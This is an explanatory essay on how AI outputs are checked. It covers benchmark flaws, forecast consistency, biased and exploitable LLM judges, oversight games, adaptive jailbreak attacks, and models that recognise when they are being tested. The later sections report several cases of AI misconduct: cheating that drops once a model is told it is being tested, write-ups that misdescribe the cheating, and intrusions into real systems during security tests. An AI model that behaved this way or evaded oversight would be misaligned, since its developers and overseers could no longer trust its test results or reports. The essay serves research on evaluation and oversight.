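Even a faithful proof may explain little. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof. When Fortnow began to present it, the supervisor asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow had none. Similarly, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof that extended Yuen's 2016 work. Yuen presumed it was correct because it came with a Lean version, but still needed time to digest it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

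### Tests that rejected correct code

The usual way to check code is to run tests on it. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for AI programming, consists of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a report of a problem, and tries to fix the problem by changing the code. The benchmark then runs the tests that failed until the project's developers fixed the problem, along with tests that passed both before and after that fix and should still pass.

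OpenAI stopped relying on the benchmark in February 2026. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a September 2026 page by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI did so because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had helped create this version of the benchmark in 2024, when it had software developers screen the tasks for such unfair tests.

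A test can reject correct code because the project's developers wrote the test with their own fix in mind. Suppose someone files a bug report asking for an error message when a file is empty. If the test checks for the developers' exact wording, a model that words the message differently will fail, even though its code does what the person asked.

Leaked problems raise scores and unfair tests lower them, so the two faults can partly offset each other's effect on the score. But if a tenth of the tasks reject every solution except the developers' own, a model that solves every task correctly without having seen those solutions should score about 90%. A score of 97% would suggest that a model remembered some of them.

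This problem affects chess engines less in matches, because an opponent's replies lead to new positions. It did affect fixed lists of chess positions, as Benn and Kopec warned about the Bratko-Kopec test.

Even a fair set of tests covers only the inputs that someone thought to include, as Colossus's developer found with perft. The tests also don't check whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project, which Stockfish's maintainers still review themselves after a change has won its matches.

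### When the answer key was wrong

For calculations, the checker is often just a list of answers. *TheoPhysEval*, an October 2026 study by Chandra and colleagues, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. It got the right final answer to 49.

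Several of those answers first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but closer examination showed that the model was right and the people had made mistakes. Under the original key, the model would have lost points for these correct answers, much as AlphaGo Zero would have if it had been scored on agreement with professional Go players.

As with endgame databases, when the model and the answer key disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong. In physics, unlike in a chess position with a dozen pieces, an expert who knows where to look can usually do this by redoing the calculation. But if graders recheck only the disagreements, they will miss any mistake the model and the key share, and their corrections can only raise the model's score.

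The answer key also covers only the final result. Two sign errors in a derivation can cancel out and leave the result correct, so someone who wants to reuse the method on another problem has to check the derivation separately.

### Chess engines as graders of language models

Language models, the general models that read and write text, can also play chess. If a conventional engine is much stronger than the model, it can grade the model's moves as experts once graded engines' moves. In the 2023 study *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct play Stockfish at different strengths. The model reached a rating of about 1750, the level of a good club player, but made an illegal move in 16% of its games.

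An engine can also grade every move during training, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues did in their 2025 study *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* The simplest reward gives a language model one point for the best move and nothing for any other, so a decent move scores the same as a terrible one. Hwang and colleagues instead rewarded the model in proportion to a chess network's estimate of how good each move was. This often worked better, but every model stopped improving far below expert level. They suspect the models understood too little about chess to begin with, so more accurate grading would probably not have helped much.

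Researchers have also used engines to correct what language models write about chess. A language model can write fluent commentary on a position it has misunderstood. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), Kim, Goh and colleagues gave a language model a chess engine's assessment of the position, along with the concepts that mattered most in it, such as king safety, and the commentary became more accurate.

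To find out whether it had improved, though, they needed human judges and a second language model, because an engine can grade a move but not the reason given for it. For example, a model might recommend the correct rook move and explain that it attacks a bishop and gives White lasting pressure. A short program can check whether the rook attacks the bishop. The engine can confirm that White is better after the move, but a score of 80 centipawns doesn't show whether lasting pressure is the reason.

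## General models where no exact checker exists

People also ask AI models for medical advice, business plans and forecasts of events years away. These tasks have no rule for deciding a winner, and the right answer may become known too late to help. Researchers have tried testing language models with three methods from games: consistency checks, comparisons between versions, and trained attackers.

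### Forecasts that contradict each other

Forecasts for 2035 can be checked for contradictions today, long before anyone can know how accurate they are. For example, a team must survive the group stage to win a tournament, so a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting that far. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran checks of this kind on two OpenAI models, using 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong.

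| Check | What must hold | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong contradictions, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | different wordings get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | a running total never falls over the years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

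Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers also repeated identical questions. Random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong contradictions.

They then told GPT-4 to formulate the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong contradictions fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the paraphrase check. On the Bayes' rule check, they rose from 30 to 35 of the 51 sets of questions, which could easily be chance. The instruction helped on one check without making the forecasts more consistent in general.

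Fluri and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. Few lawyers would defend both decisions in such a pair, though they may disagree about who deserves bail.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A consistent forecaster can still be wrong, just as an engine that rates every position as even passes every mirror test. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested how closely consistency is related to accuracy. They had eight language models forecast events from mid-2024, after the models' training data ended, and measured accuracy with the Brier score. This is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.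 A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit that a bettor could guarantee. Suppose a model gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning an election. A bettor who sells a $1 ticket on each for 60 cents collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The researchers used a more realistic market, in which prices move as people trade. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

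−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

Forecasts of 50% and 60% score 0.010, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing the negation check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% score 0.057, although both pairs add up to a total ten points away from 100%. The measure is stricter near certainty, where a ten-point gap is a much larger disagreement about the odds. By this standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed the check on 58% of the questions from forecasting websites.

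The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy across the models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose exactly in step, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Either event happens" check | 0.14 | −0.24 |
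| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on college exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. Some of the correlation probably arises because better models do better at everything, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

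The conditional check requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). It may predict accuracy better because it is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who says 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks, but fails this one because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by removing its contradictions. Their program sent GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until no bettor could guarantee a profit from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. Training a model to pass a known set of checks might therefore make those checks useless as a test. The researchers have published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so anyone can run them now and compare the forecasts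 with the outcomes later.

### Language models on transformed chess boards

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave language models some of the tests that others had given Stockfish and Leela. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluated 500 pairs of positions for each transformation. The researchers called a pair consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. That is a very lenient limit by the standards of engine testing.

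No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs when boards without pawns were rotated 180 degrees. The models often misread the board. They declined to score 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, compared with 355 before rotation. In 818 of those answers, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour. A chess engine can also misjudge a position, but its input code doesn't add pieces that aren't on the board.

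An average can hide such failures. GPT-5.1's scores for the two positions in a rotated pair differed by 2,531 centipawns on average, the most of any model, while DeepSeek Chat's differed by 997. But DeepSeek Chat's average came from only 32 pairs, because it refused to score many of the others or reported a forced mate in them. Of all 500 pairs, DeepSeek Chat was consistent on 1.6% and GPT-5.1 on 2.8%.

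The models did better when the researchers swapped the colours, reflected the board left to right, or described the position in words. The scores still differed by more than 300 centipawns in 13.0% to 40.9% of the pairs with two ordinary scores. With rotation excluded, the ranking of the models by consistency nearly matched their ranking by agreement with Stockfish. This fits the forecasting results, but the comparison covers only six models. Five of the six answered without reasoning first, and the tests date from late 2025, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

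### Ratings that depend on a judge

Developers can compare two versions of a language model much as Stockfish's developers compare engines. On public leaderboards, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings similar to chess Elo ratings.

But a chess result follows from the rules, while a vote records a preference. Suppose two models give equally good advice, and voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The model with longer answers will then lead by

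400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4) ≈ 70 points.

Another million votes would make this figure more precise without removing the bias.

Developers often replace the voters with a language model, which is faster and cheaper. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when they showed it two similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. A tester can cancel this order bias by showing every pair in both orders, much as Fishtest does with its paired games, but this doesn't correct a preference for long answers or a mistake that the judge shares with the model being tested.

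In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao and colleagues found that language models judging responses against a reference answer often marked as correct a response that contained only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". A model trained against such a judge can learn to produce the phrase instead of the answer.

Repeated attempts inflate these ratings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions on a leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Fishtest limits tries to four or five for the same reason.

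### Can a weaker judge oversee a stronger model?

One proposal for judging models that know more than the judge is to have two of them argue for opposite answers, so that each points out the other's mistakes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Language models acting as judges did so 76% and 48% of the time, respectively.

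The debaters could quote from the story, and a program verified the quotations, so the judges had some facts they could rely on without trusting either side. A judge of long-term business advice usually would not have such facts.

A weak supervisor can also train a stronger model, and chess puzzles provide a way to measure how well this works because their solutions are known. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had a small language model label puzzles with the moves it thought best, and trained a larger model on those labels. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the training had closed:

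(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor).

If the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, its student solves 46%, and a student trained on the correct answers solves 70%, then the supervisor's training has closed 40% of the gap between 30% and 70%. In the chess experiments, the share closed was near zero for the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student.

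Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. They fitted curves showing how performance in four such games depends on a model's general strength. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger model were 400 Elo points ahead and the overseers could work in a chain. In the chain, each overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the next overseer.

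| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below the opponent can expect to score about 9%. The estimates fall further for stronger models. These estimates are extrapolations from simple games, and the general ratings came from a leaderboard based on human votes, so any bias in those votes carries over. The researchers could tell whether the overseer had succeeded because they knew who the deceiver was or where the backdoor was, but outside an experiment, an overseer who misses a backdoor may never find out.

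### Attackers trained against language models

Researchers attack language models much as they attacked KataGo. They keep the model fixed, try many inputs, and train or adjust the attacker according to what works. They may try to make the model give dangerous instructions or follow a command hidden in a web page.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the attackers were programs that learned by trial and error, and others were people. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. KataGo's defences had also done much worse against new attacks than against known ones.

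A defence can still make attacks harder. In early 2025 Anthropic added filters to one of its models, and the success rate of a fixed set of automated attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. When the company invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four people got through all eight levels within about a week.

An attacker with access to a model's internal workings can look for weak points directly. Besides the bail test, Fluri and colleagues tested a small language model trained to predict whether a court would find a human rights violation. When they reworded a random fact of the case, the model changed its decision only if it had been nearly undecided. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, it switched to predicting a violation in half of the cases where it had predicted none. Random rewording alone would have made the model look much more reliable than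 it was.

In Go, a program could apply the rules to determine whether the attacker had won. A program can also determine whether some attacks on language models succeeded, for instance by checking whether the model sent an email to the attacker's address. It is harder to determine whether a page of instructions is actually dangerous, so researchers often use another model as the judge. A trained attacker may then learn to fool the judge instead of the model under attack.

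### Models that recognise a test

A chess engine receives a position, some settings and perhaps a clock. Nothing in that input distinguishes a test on Fishtest from a tournament game, so the engine has no way to play differently in a test. A language model, however, reads text that may reveal that someone is testing it.

In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported an experiment in which two of Anthropic's models worked on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

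| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

On a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next best model in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws. peralice at first suspected that the graders had wrongly flagged some honest solutions, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of them sounded fine. A closer look showed the descriptions didn't match the numbers in the code. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The warning line is also far more obvious than the clues in a typical test.

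Anthropic looks for this problem in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading that activity examined each transcript of the model's behavioural tests, and a judge scored the findings. They concluded that in 43% of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and this had affected a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

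cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of all its tests. If its behaviour in the other tests carries over to real use, but every choice shaped by test recognition would otherwise have been bad, the true rate could be as high as 44%. If test recognition caused all the observed misbehaviour, the true rate could be 0. Neither extreme is likely, but the 43% figure alone doesn't narrow the range.

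It can also be dangerous for a model to mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

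Finding these cases also took several attempts. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and the fourth was in a set it had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity, but that result depends partly on how well one of the company's own models recognises misconduct by other models.

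### METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic has to combine evidence of this kind into a judgment about whether its models are safe to use. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Its reasons included that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment would probably have been discovered. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

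METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

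That doubt limits how reassuring a clean result can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If the tests would catch such a fault 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 8%. Poker researchers had the same problem when local best response won nothing from a program, but they could try the method on other programs whose exploitability they had calculated exactly. Tests for misalignment can't be calibrated this way because nobody has an exact measure of it.

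Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published benchmarks. Chess developers had the same benchmark problem with fixed lists of test positions, but they could test their engines in matches instead.

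METR's October review was also fairly brief. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had much more access to unpublished data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks from AI systems that automate AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
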